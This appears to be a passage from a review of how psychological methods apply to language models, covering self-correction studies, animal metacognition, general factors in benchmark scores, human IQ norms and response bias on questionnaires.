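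The label had a small effect on ratings but none on corrections. However, correction was perfect, which left no room for a difference, and the researchers had supplied the answers. Telling a model that it wrote a sentence gives it no memory of doing so, so the experiment tests how models respond to labels and provides little evidence about self-monitoring.

Tsui (2025) found a much larger effect in *Self-Correction Bench*, which gave 14 open-source models, none of them trained for long reasoning, the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own output. The models often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own output, a "blind spot" that Tsui puts at 64.5%. This is the reverse of what self-monitoring predicts. It also doesn't fit rereading alone, because a competent reader would catch the error in both places. Adding "Wait" after the model's output reduced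 the blind spot by 89.3%. The simplest interpretation is that these models could find the errors by reading, but had learned from their training text to look for them mainly in what other people wrote.

Language models add a complication that human test-takers don't, because a model's activations depend on the text so far and not on who typed it. If researchers paste an answer exactly where the model would have written it, the model computes the same activations as if it had written the answer itself. Moving the answer into the user's message does change the activations, but it also changes the conversational role, which seems to have mattered a lot in Tsui's experiment. A cleaner test would have a different model of similar ability read the same text and predict where the errors are. If the original model consistently predicts its own errors better, it probably has information the other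 model lacks.

### Removing text and altering activations

Researchers can test whether the content of a model's doubts affects its accuracy by replacing them with neutral text of the same length. Deleting the doubts would also shorten the trace, and a longer trace might help whatever it says, because the model does more computation with each token it writes. If accuracy still falls when neutral text replaces the doubts, their content matters. That would count against the explanation that the doubts are only learned phrasing, but it wouldn't show where they came from.

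Altering a model's activations tests the internal causes of its behaviour more directly. But researchers could find an internal state that makes the model write "wait" more often and mistake it for an error signal, when it may only be a tendency to use the word. A real error signal should differ between right and wrong answers before any doubt appears in the text, and altering it should affect several kinds of behaviour, such as stated confidence and the decision to start over. Lin requires causal interventions of this kind for claims that a model works as a human mind does, but not for descriptions of its behaviour, such as the claim that its doubts usually follow its errors.

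### A critic with the same blind spots

*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) gives a structural reason to expect little from a model's self-criticism. The same parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, produce both the answer and the critique, so the critique is subject to the same errors and blind spots. In people, by contrast, monitoring is at least partly separate from the processes that produce a response. Han and colleagues expect an early mistake to spread through a model's later steps and warn that further rounds of reflection may make the model more confident in it.

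The argument is convincing for false beliefs. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will probably accept that date however often it checks. The argument is weaker for slips. If the sampling program happens to pick an unlikely token, the model can use the same parameters to identify it as unlikely a moment later. Checking may also draw on different knowledge from solving. A model that has difficulty solving an equation may easily substitute the proposed solution and find that the two sides disagree.

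Tsui's results also count against the simple version, because the same model that missed an error in its own output caught it in the user's message. This happened with planted errors and with some that the models had made themselves. Fine-tuning on only 5,306 examples of error correction reduced this blind spot by 76%. Much of the failure therefore depended on when the models applied their existing knowledge.

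Han and colleagues predict from their argument that, with the same number of revisions, a model will improve more with an outside check, such as the result of running its code, than with its own critique. This is very likely true, but it would also hold for almost any problem-solver, including a person whose monitoring is entirely separate from their problem-solving, so it is little evidence about shared parameters. Their prediction about discrimination is more useful. Without outside help, self-correction should improve answers only to the extent that the model's critique separates right answers from wrong ones. Where it doesn't, revision will spoil about as many answers as it fixes, or more.

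A sharper test would compare the model with an equally able critic that has different parameters. The critic should find more of the model's errors than the model does if shared blind spots dominate, and fewer if private information dominates. Both effects could exist at once, so a tie would not show that either is absent.

### What "pattern matching" leaves open

People who doubt that models reflect often say that the models are only matching patterns. This can mean that a model repeats stored text, or that it reacts to surface features such as the length of a problem. Both claims can be tested, and either one, if true, would be evidence against self-monitoring in that particular case. But "matching patterns" can also mean that a model relies on regularities it learned from data. That is true of nearly everything a trained network does, so it doesn't show whether the model is reflecting.

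A learned pattern could implement monitoring. If training rewards correct final answers, a network might learn that a certain combination of activations usually precedes a mistake, and begin to restart its work whenever that combination occurs. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes a tiny artificial network that acquired something similar through simulated evolution, without anyone building in the rule. The network memorised a pattern and declined a later memory test based on the state of its own memory.

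Human metacognition depends on learning too. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, note that it develops late in childhood, varies between cultures and seems to depend partly on explicit instruction. It would be strange to disqualify a model's monitoring because the model learned it. It is more useful to ask whether the reflective behaviour responds to the place in a text where such phrases usually appear, the content of the written answer, or the state of the processing that produced the answer.

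### Can behaviour be enough?

Han and colleagues adopt a functional standard much like Google DeepMind's. They judge a system by whether it detects and corrects errors, not by whether it does so as a brain would. A user may not care how a model catches its mistakes if it does so reliably. But Han and colleagues don't think a convincing reasoning trace is enough, because the reasoning a model writes down is not always what led to its answer.

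The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument that even perfect behaviour would not be enough to show intelligence, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour, with all the replies written in advance by programmers. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine responds sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

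Block doesn't require that processing to be human. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but their minds worked quite differently. He claims only that some ways of producing the behaviour don't count as intelligent. He compares his machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

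One objection is that nobody could build the machine, which by Block's rough estimate would need 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes his reading of the example and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

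The size of the lookup table matters more for evidence than for definitions. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a post defending such tests, summarises Block's argument as the worry that a machine might just have memorised its behaviour. No real model can store a reply to every possible conversation, so success on a wide range of new problems is good evidence against pure memorisation. It is weaker evidence against a smaller machine Block also describes, which combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. That program matched key words to replies, so if a user mentioned their father, it replied with a question about what else came to mind about him. A model that writes "wait" after every long calculation could be using a similarly simple trick.

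Block's conclusion is hard to avoid for self-monitoring, because the term refers to where the information comes from. But behaviour can still be evidence of the source if the experiment withholds the information from the reader, or varies the information while keeping the text the same.

### Animals that decline hard trials

Psychologists have argued for three decades about how to do this with animals, which can't describe their doubts. *Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) recounts the 1995 experiment that began the dispute. A dolphin learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. Pressing a third paddle replaced the trial with an easier one. The dolphin used the third paddle most for tones just below 2,100 Hz, where it was most likely to make a mistake. It also swam to the paddles quickly on easy trials and hesitated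 on hard ones.

The dolphin might have known that it was unsure, or it might have learned to avoid a range of tones that had often led to a penalty. It could also have used its own hesitation as a cue. Hampton points out that animals respond more slowly when they are about to err, so an animal could learn to decline whenever it notices a delay. The equivalent in a language model is a long reasoning trace, which anyone can see and may be able to use to predict an error without access to the model's activations. Hampton adds that an animal may decline just because it has no stronger tendency to respond in another way.

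Researchers have designed experiments to test each of these explanations. Using new stimuli shows whether the animal depends on familiar ones. Letting the animal decline before it sees the test removes both the hesitation and the competition between responses. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that when Hampton did this with rhesus monkeys, they were more often correct on memory tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. Smith and colleagues describe another experiment, in which monkeys judged whether two patterns had the same density of dots and could decline to answer. No single pattern signalled difficulty, but the monkeys still declined the hardest comparisons, and their responses correlated at .98 with those of people.

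Smith's group also delayed the rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials, so that the animals couldn't connect them with particular stimuli. One of two monkeys still declined trials adaptively. It declined equally often at two levels of difficulty, even though it was right on 95% of the trials it attempted at one level and 24% at the other. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that it wasn't following its history of rewards. That seems right, but the monkey wasn't tracking its accuracy very closely either.

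Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys do more than learn associations, but they argue that one mental process can control another without representing it. For example, attention controls perception, and nobody considers that metacognition. A monkey facing a hard choice may foresee that neither response is likely to bring food, find the gamble unattractive and take the safe option. These predictions are about the world, not the monkey's own mind. They cite an experiment in which people did both a task like the monkeys' and one that required them to state their confidence. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. They concede that people could have two separate kinds of metacognition, but see little reason to think so.

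Carruthers and Williams require more than self-monitoring as defined here. A model could restart its work because of a private error signal without representing anything like "I am uncertain", and it would still be using information that a reader lacks. Whether it also represented its uncertainty would matter for other abilities, such as accurately explaining why it restarted.

Researchers have moved towards accepting that some animals monitor their own cognition. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, concludes that monkeys sometimes use private signals. A simultaneous second task harmed their monitoring more than the judgements they were monitoring, which suggests that the two are substantially distinct. Their skill carried over to other kinds of test, but sometimes only weakly, so a model's failure to carry its expressions of uncertainty over to a new task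 wouldn't prove that it had never monitored itself. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor some of their cognitive processes. They also note that people rely on external cues when judging their own knowledge, so finding such a cue doesn't automatically rule out metacognition.

Behaviour alone has rarely settled what kind of process produces it. Some of the more direct evidence comes from altering the brain. *Knowing Ourselves Together* reports that switching off parts of the prefrontal cortex in rodents and monkeys can change how well their confidence separates right from wrong responses, independently of how well they do the task. This suggests a further computation beyond the one that produces the answer, although that computation could be automatic.

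## Whether the general factor across models is general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold, and the general factor is a statistical summary of it. Several research groups have found a positive manifold across language models too, and it is stronger than the one in people. Whether it shows general intelligence depends on why the scores rise together, which can't be determined from the correlations alone.

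### How factor analysis works

Suppose 500 people take four tests, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Arithmetic | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | .56 | .48 | .40 |
| Number series | .56 | 1 | .42 | .35 |
| Arithmetic | .48 | .42 | 1 | .30 |
| Mental rotation | .40 | .35 | .30 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so the table shows a positive manifold. The analyst assumes that a single unseen quantity, the factor, lies behind all four scores. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is the only thing two tests share, their correlation must equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5 reproduce the whole table. For example, vocabulary and number series correlate at .8 × .7 = .56.

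The loadings can be calculated from the correlations in the table. The product of vocabulary's correlations with number series and arithmetic, divided by the correlation between those two tests, is .56 × .48 / .42 = .64, and the square root of .64 is vocabulary's loading of .8. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of its scores) that the factor accounts for. That share is 64% for vocabulary, 25% for mental rotation, and about 44% on average over the four tests.

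Real tables never fit this neatly. If two verbal tests correlated more strongly than their loadings implied, the analyst would add a narrower verbal factor. Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep, retaining only those larger than the factors in random data of the same shape.

Some researchers use principal component analysis instead. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, including variance due to chance or to the peculiarities of one test. It therefore gives higher percentages, such as 57% for the invented table, so comparing figures from the two methods can mislead.

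### Three studies of language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took their data from a public leaderboard of 3,862 models. Many were slight variants of one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed models with nearly identical scores, and models of the same size with similar names, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from CHC theory: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading, and specialised knowledge.

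Every pair of tests correlated positively, at .73 on average, compared with about .45 to .50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. But the analysis did not find the four broad abilities. The statistical model Ilić and Gignac had planned produced negative variances, which are impossible, and a single factor fitted the data poorly. They settled on a general factor and a narrower factor for reading and knowledge, but had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what those factors explained.

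The comparison with people is uneven because half of the 12 tests had more than 500 questions each, which makes scores more reliable and raises correlations. None involved images or spatial reasoning, so the tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery. These differences probably don't fully explain the higher correlations among models, because the six shortest tests still correlated at .63 on average, compared with .55 to .60 for the verbal tests in a standard adult battery.

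In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even larger factor in newer models. They analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, including tests of science, competition mathematics, programming and following instructions. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, with loadings between .77 and .94. They see this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since ten tests that rank models in much the same way provide less information than their number suggests.

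*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the general factor over time. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing, so the main analysis uses 19 models with complete results on five tests: a broad academic exam, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and short programming tasks. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40 to 60% in people.

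The "fall" in the title is a drop from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among models released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes this to AI companies beginning to specialise after first following the same approach of training ever larger models on more text. Each percentage comes from only seven models, though. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores close to the maximum have less room to vary, which can weaken correlations even if companies don't specialise. For models released after September 2024, the figure was 64% on four of the tests, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test.

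Krakauer also found that after removing the general component, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at .59, and school arithmetic and programming at .53. Correlations between the two pairs were mostly negative, as low as −.80. Krakauer interprets the pairs as reasoning and execution, and the negative correlations as trade-offs that the general component had hidden.

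Much of this pattern follows from the method. When five tests have nearly equal loadings, removing the general component is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on at least one other. This forces the remaining correlations to average about −.25, and Krakauer reports −.24. The two pairs could still reflect real specialisation, but the evidence is weak. In Krakauer's parallel analysis, no component after the first was larger than chance would produce. The link between competition mathematics and science also fell from .92 to .13 between the two periods.

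### What the factor describes

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how any one model works or how capable it is. If every model scored 95% on every test, there would be no differences between them and therefore no factor. Weak models can also produce a strong factor, as in the study by Ilić and Gignac, where the models solved only 18% of school arithmetic problems on average. A strong factor is therefore no evidence of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a level of ability.

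Krakauer distinguishes two senses of "general factor", a statistical regularity and a single capacity that causes it. Psychologists still dispute whether people have such a capacity. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed one alternative in 1916, that each test draws on many small skills and scores correlate because tests share some of them. Suppose a history exam and a programming test each need 100 independent skills of equal importance and share 50 of them, such as following formatting instructions. The scores will correlate at .50 without any general capacity.

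The size of a factor doesn't show what it measures either. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and found that one component, called the "c-factor", accounted for 81.5% of the variance. It persisted after a statistical control for reasoning, which suggests that it is not just reasoning. But that control doesn't account for other things that could raise all the scores, such as the quality of a model's training data. Researchers could call the dominant factor creativity or intelligence depending on whether they started with creative tasks or exams.

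Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of .79 between those in the same category and .68 between those in different categories. Campbell and Fiske would have looked for a clearer gap as evidence that the categories measure distinct abilities. A mathematics benchmark seems to measure largely what the other benchmarks measure.

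The models are also less independent than a sample of people. Most share a basic network design and learned from overlapping web text, and developers often make a new model by training an existing one a little further. Ilić and Gignac got similar results from samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so near-duplicates probably don't explain the general factor they found. But models can be related without being near-duplicates. If one family of models learned from better text than another, its members may do better on every test, and the analysis will count that one advantage many times.

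Progress over time causes a similar problem. Developers build new models to beat old ones, so the oldest models in a sample tend to do badly at everything and the newest tend to do well. Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations between benchmarks that span many years. Krakauer corrected for it by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The average correlation between the five tests fell from .82 to .71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the positive manifold remained, so progress over time explains only part of it.

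### Size as a common cause

Suppose three models with different numbers of parameters take a history test and an algebra test, and a tenfold increase in parameters adds an average of 20 points to each score.

| Parameters | History score | Algebra score | Score expected from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| 10 billion | 44 | 56 | 50 |
| 100 billion | 73 | 67 | 70 |

The three models' scores on the history and algebra tests correlate at .87, but only because the models differ in size. The small and large models do better at history and worse at algebra than their size predicts, and the medium model does the reverse. If all three had been the same size, those that did better at history would have done worse at algebra.

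The models in the study by Ilić and Gignac ranged from about 100 million to 238 billion parameters, and human adults don't differ in any comparable way. Size correlated at .54 with the general factor, so it accounted for a little over a quarter of the differences in that factor. Scores rose steeply with size up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as recognising sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was .64, and it fell to .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold, but much of it remains. Some of the remainder could still come from the amount of training text, which may differ greatly between models of the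 same size.

Kearns proposed the structured capabilities model to separate a model's scale from its abilities. Ordinary factor analysis treats each test score as a weighted sum of abilities plus an error specific to the test. The structured model adds a second equation, in which each ability depends partly on size:

score = sum of (loading × ability) + error

ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

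Because of the logarithm, growing from 1 to 10 billion parameters has the same effect as growing from 10 to 100 billion. The remainder is the part of an ability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also rescaled the scores because accuracy often follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, staying near chance at first, then climbing, then leveling off.

In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of their shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion, just a proxy for model size.

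Kearns's results don't support this conclusion very well. A version with rescaled scores but no information about size produced almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The three factors can also correlate with one another, so a general factor could still exist above them, as in CHC theory.

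The general factor could reflect a real general ability even if it matched model size perfectly. A larger network might give a model one general ability that improves all its scores, or thousands of separate skills at once. Controlling for size would weaken the correlations between scores in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right. Similarly, controlling for hours of training would shrink the differences in fitness between cyclists because training makes people fit, not because fitness isn't real.

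Experiments on individual models might help tell these possibilities apart. Kearns suggests altering the parts of a network linked to an ability. If one alteration lowered scores on very different reasoning tests but left the model's grasp of language intact, a shared capacity would become more plausible.

### Intelligence or achievement

Psychologists distinguish intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from achievement, which is what someone has already learned. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell which of the two it reflected. Their tests favoured achievement. Three covered specialised knowledge, such as law and medicine, and two of the three reasoning tests consisted of mathematics problems. The test that loaded most highly on the factor, at .96, combined questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics. Broad training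 on textbooks could help a model with nearly all of these tests.

In 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new set of tests, which a computer would have to take using only the programming it already had. Today's models come closer to meeting this condition than that version of Watson, which IBM had designed for the quiz. But it is hard to be sure that a test is new to them, because their training data may have included its questions.

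Matrix puzzles come fairly close to this ideal in human testing. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing and chooses the figure that completes the pattern. The puzzles require little knowledge, and psychologists regard them as a good measure of reasoning. Psychologists also use them to estimate general intelligence, because people who do well on them tend to do well on other mental tests. The study by Ilić and Gignac included no matrix puzzles.

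Haznitrama and colleagues gave 140 of the puzzles, as images, to ten models. If the puzzles measured general ability in models as they do in people, models with higher scores should also have had higher averages on other benchmarks, but the correlation was only .09. Puzzle scores correlated at .87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Visual reasoning in models might therefore be an ability largely separate from what most benchmarks measure.

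The samples are too small to conclude much from. With ten models, a correlation of .09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.57 to .68. The correlation of .87 comes from only six models, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 while the others scored below 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation is about .65. Three of the ten models also scored about as well as guessing on the puzzles, so their scores contain almost no information about reasoning.

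Poor vision could also explain the low correlation. Nearly everyone who takes Raven's test can see the figures clearly, so differences in people's scores come mostly from reasoning. The models, however, sometimes described features that were not in the images, and the highest score, 49%, came from Qwen3-VL, a model built to work with images as well as text. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a large general component and a small second one of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the second component were good at acting as agents but bad at vision and mathematics, which suggests that vision varies partly independently of general performance. An image puzzle may therefore measure reasoning in people but a mixture of reasoning and vision in models, which would violate measurement invariance.

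The result for the image puzzles does not hold for every test adapted from psychology. Haznitrama and her co-authors combined their puzzles with two other tests, one in which the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and one in which it must adjust when an unstated rule changes. The models' overall scores on this battery correlated at .86 with their average scores on other benchmarks.

### Predicting new tasks

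A defender of the general factor could reply that its cause doesn't matter as long as it predicts how models will do on new tasks. Psychologists value the general factor in people partly because it predicts success at school and at work. Epoch AI already rates AI models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 59 benchmarks and currently covers 264 models. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that gives the expected score at any value of the index.

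There is good evidence that a few numbers can predict a model's score on many benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analysed a table of public scores with 84 rows and 133 columns, and found that two dimensions captured most of the variation. Its program, BenchPress, uses this structure to estimate missing scores. BenchPress is unreliable for models whose strengths and weaknesses are unlike those of any other model in the table, and nobody has yet tested it on more specialised areas such as speech and robotics.

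Predicting the results of stronger models from those of weaker ones is harder. Kearns describes earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, who did this for complex tasks using the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or computing power.

Kearns ran a similar test. He hid one of the 19 tasks at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 with model size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with the structured capabilities model. A model's performance on other tasks predicted its scores much better than its size did. The difference between the two better methods could easily be due to chance.

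Both of those methods used five dimensions, so their success is evidence for a small set of abilities at least as much as for a single general one. The predictions were also poor for some tasks. Even the structured model had an average squared error of 5.88 on a task about the timing of events.

These studies use benchmark scores to predict other benchmark scores. The general factor in people has stronger support because it also predicts outcomes outside testing. Similar evidence for models would be, for example, that models with a higher index make fewer mistakes in a firm's accounts, even after controlling for their scores on accounting tests.

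The cause of the factor also matters to anyone who wants to change a model rather than choose one. A firm with no results for a new task can reasonably pick the model with the highest index. But a developer who trains a model on algebra can't assume that its history score will rise too. Algebra and history scores may correlate across models only because developers have usually improved both at once, by training larger models on more text.

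## Comparing model scores with human norms

To compare a model with people, researchers use norms, which are the distribution of scores in a reference group of people who took the same test.

### What percentiles and IQ scores mean

A percentile is the share of the reference group that scored lower than the test-taker. An IQ score gives much the same information on another scale. The publisher of an IQ test tries it on a large sample of people, then converts the scores so that the sample's average becomes 100 and its standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) becomes 15:

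IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − sample average) / sample standard deviation

An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the average, or about the 84th percentile. Both numbers give a position in a group, not an amount of ability, so they change when the group changes.

*Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) reports how ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts with simple question-answering software, scored on the verbal part of a Wechsler test for young children. The test has separate norms for each age, but a database has no age, so the researchers tried several. ConceptNet's verbal IQ was 100 by the norms for four-year-olds, 88 by those for five-year-olds and 72 by those for seven-year-olds. The same set of answers therefore placed it at roughly the 50th, 21st or 3rd percentile, depending on the age chosen.

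Ohlsson and his co-authors reject the conclusion that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. It scored above the average for that age on defining words and below it on explaining everyday situations. Depending on which three of the five verbal subtests they counted, it ranked from the 21st to the 79th percentile of four-year-olds. On a practice item with three clues to the word "lion", the last of which described a big yellowish-brown cat, its best guess was "dog".

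In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave ten language models most of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used adult IQ test. They had to choose an age group for comparison and used the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Most models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and the 99.5th on working memory. Those that could process images scored between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles on perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and finding what is missing from a picture.

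These results can't be combined into a full IQ because the team left out the processing speed tests, which they saw no faithful way to give to a model. A single number would have been misleading anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on verbal comprehension and 81 on perceptual reasoning. The average, 113, would suggest a fairly bright person and hide the 64-point gap between the two scores.

Human norms also can't separate models that reach a test's maximum score. The longest digit sequence on the adult test has nine digits, and several models reached the maximum working memory score of 150, which only about one person in 2,300 would reach. A follow-up study, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026), introduced harder tests with sequences of up to 1,600 items and normed them on models instead of people. These tests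 track progress better, with the odds of a right answer more than 50 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But a score relative to other models doesn't show how many people the model would beat.

### Equal scores, unequal ability

A percentile compares scores. Comparing abilities requires measurement invariance, the condition that the test relates to the ability in the same way in both groups. In the simplest version, a score has three parts:

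score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the score expected at an ability of zero, and the loading is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. Comparing average abilities requires both to be equal across the groups. Under Sühr and colleagues' stricter definition, people and models of equal ability must have the same distribution of scores, including the error.

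Suppose each unit of memory ability adds half a point to the score on a memory test, for both people and models. The intercept is 10 for people but 30 for models, because the material to remember stays in the prompt. Ignoring error, a person with an ability of 80 scores 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 50, and a model with half that ability gets the same score, 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50.

Comparisons among the models are still valid in this example. If one model scores 60 and another scores 50, both scores include the extra 20 points, so the ten-point gap still represents 20 units of ability. Comparing a gap between models with a gap between humans would also require equal loadings. If each unit of ability added only a quarter of a point in models, instead of half a point, the same ten-point gap would represent 40 units.

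Lin therefore considers equal loadings necessary but not sufficient for comparing average scores. For questionnaires with a few ordered answers, such as "agree a little" and "agree strongly", Lin also requires the points where respondents switch from one answer to the next to be equal.

Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they estimate intercepts and loadings from several tests of it. If people and models with equal scores on three memory tests differ by 20 points on a fourth, the fourth probably has a different intercept for models than for people. But if something other than memory adds 20 points to models' scores on all four, the data look the same as if models had better memories. No statistical analysis of the scores can separate these explanations, so researchers would have to change how they give the tests, for example by letting people see the material during the test,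 as models can.

### Agreeing with everything

Questionnaires provide the most direct evidence that invariance fails. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 29 instruments measuring personality or willingness to take risks to 56 models. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people on the personality scales and 1,507 people on the risk measures.

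Their method relies on reversed items. A scale for neuroticism might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a five-point scale, an anxious person might answer 4 to the first and 2 to the second. A respondent who tends to agree with everything might answer 4 to both. Meyer and her colleagues separate the two tendencies like this:

trait = 3 + (average on normal items − average on reversed items) / 2

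bias = (average on normal items + average on reversed items) / 2 − 3

The anxious person has a trait score of 4 and no bias. The agreeable respondent has a trait score of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and a bias of 1.

On the five personality scales, people who agreed more with the normal items agreed less with the reversed ones, with correlations from −.69 to −.82. Among models the correlations were positive, from .61 to .81, so models that gave high answers to one kind of item usually gave high answers to the other. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90% of the variation between models on these scales to response bias, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people.

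The bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Across all 29 instruments, models' answers became less consistent as the balance between normal and reversed items increased, with a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 in people. On instruments with almost no reversed items, a standard measure of reliability was .85 to .96 for models, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, it fell to about zero or below.

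The percentages describe differences between models, so they partly depend on how much the models' traits vary. If training had made all 56 models equally agreeable, bias would account for all the variation in their scores, even if each model's agreeableness were perfectly stable. The result is also weaker for the strongest models. Only ten of the 56 were proprietary, and their typical bias matched the median person's on two of the five scales and was about twice as large on two others.

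A low bias also doesn't guarantee that the rest is personality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes work by Salecha and colleagues in which models shifted towards socially desirable answers by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items. More capable models shifted further. Meyer's method would count such a shift as part of the trait, because a model that answers so as to appear calm agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things".

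These results don't carry over directly to ability tests, which have right answers. A model that always picks the first of four options will get about 25% on a test with a balanced answer key, so response bias can't explain a high score, though it can still distort one. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-30B, an old model, chose option A for 34.6% of questions and D for 15.8%, although each was right equally often.

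### Giving people the model's version of the test

Haznitrama and colleagues come closer to testing invariance for abilities with their NeuroCognition battery, because they changed the conditions for people as well as for models. The battery has three tests, each in text and image versions, and they gave it to ten models.

The first test uses Raven-style matrix puzzles. In the text version, each cell of the grid contains a string of characters, and the rule might be that strings get longer from left to right.

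In the second test, the computer hides a token in one of eight boxes, and the player opens boxes until the token turns up. It then moves to a box that has not held it before. A good player avoids boxes that can't contain it. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token. The score is the share of tokens found, reduced for avoidable mistakes:

score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

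The third test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses needed to get five in a row.

A model always has its earlier moves in the prompt. The researchers therefore tested 11 people twice on the boxes and the cards, once from memory and once with the full history on screen. These were the average scores, out of a maximum of 1:

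| Condition | From memory | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, text, easy | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Boxes, text, hard | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Boxes, image and text, easy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Boxes, image and text, hard | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Boxes, image, easy | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Boxes, image, hard | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Cards, text, easy | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Cards, text, hard | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Cards, image, easy | 0.79 | 0.86 |
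| Cards, image, hard | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Seeing the history raised people's scores by up to 0.13 on the hard box tests, which gives a rough estimate of the advantage of a visible history. Comparing a model with people working from memory would make that advantage look like part of the model's ability. Participants attributed most of their mistakes with the boxes to forgetting.

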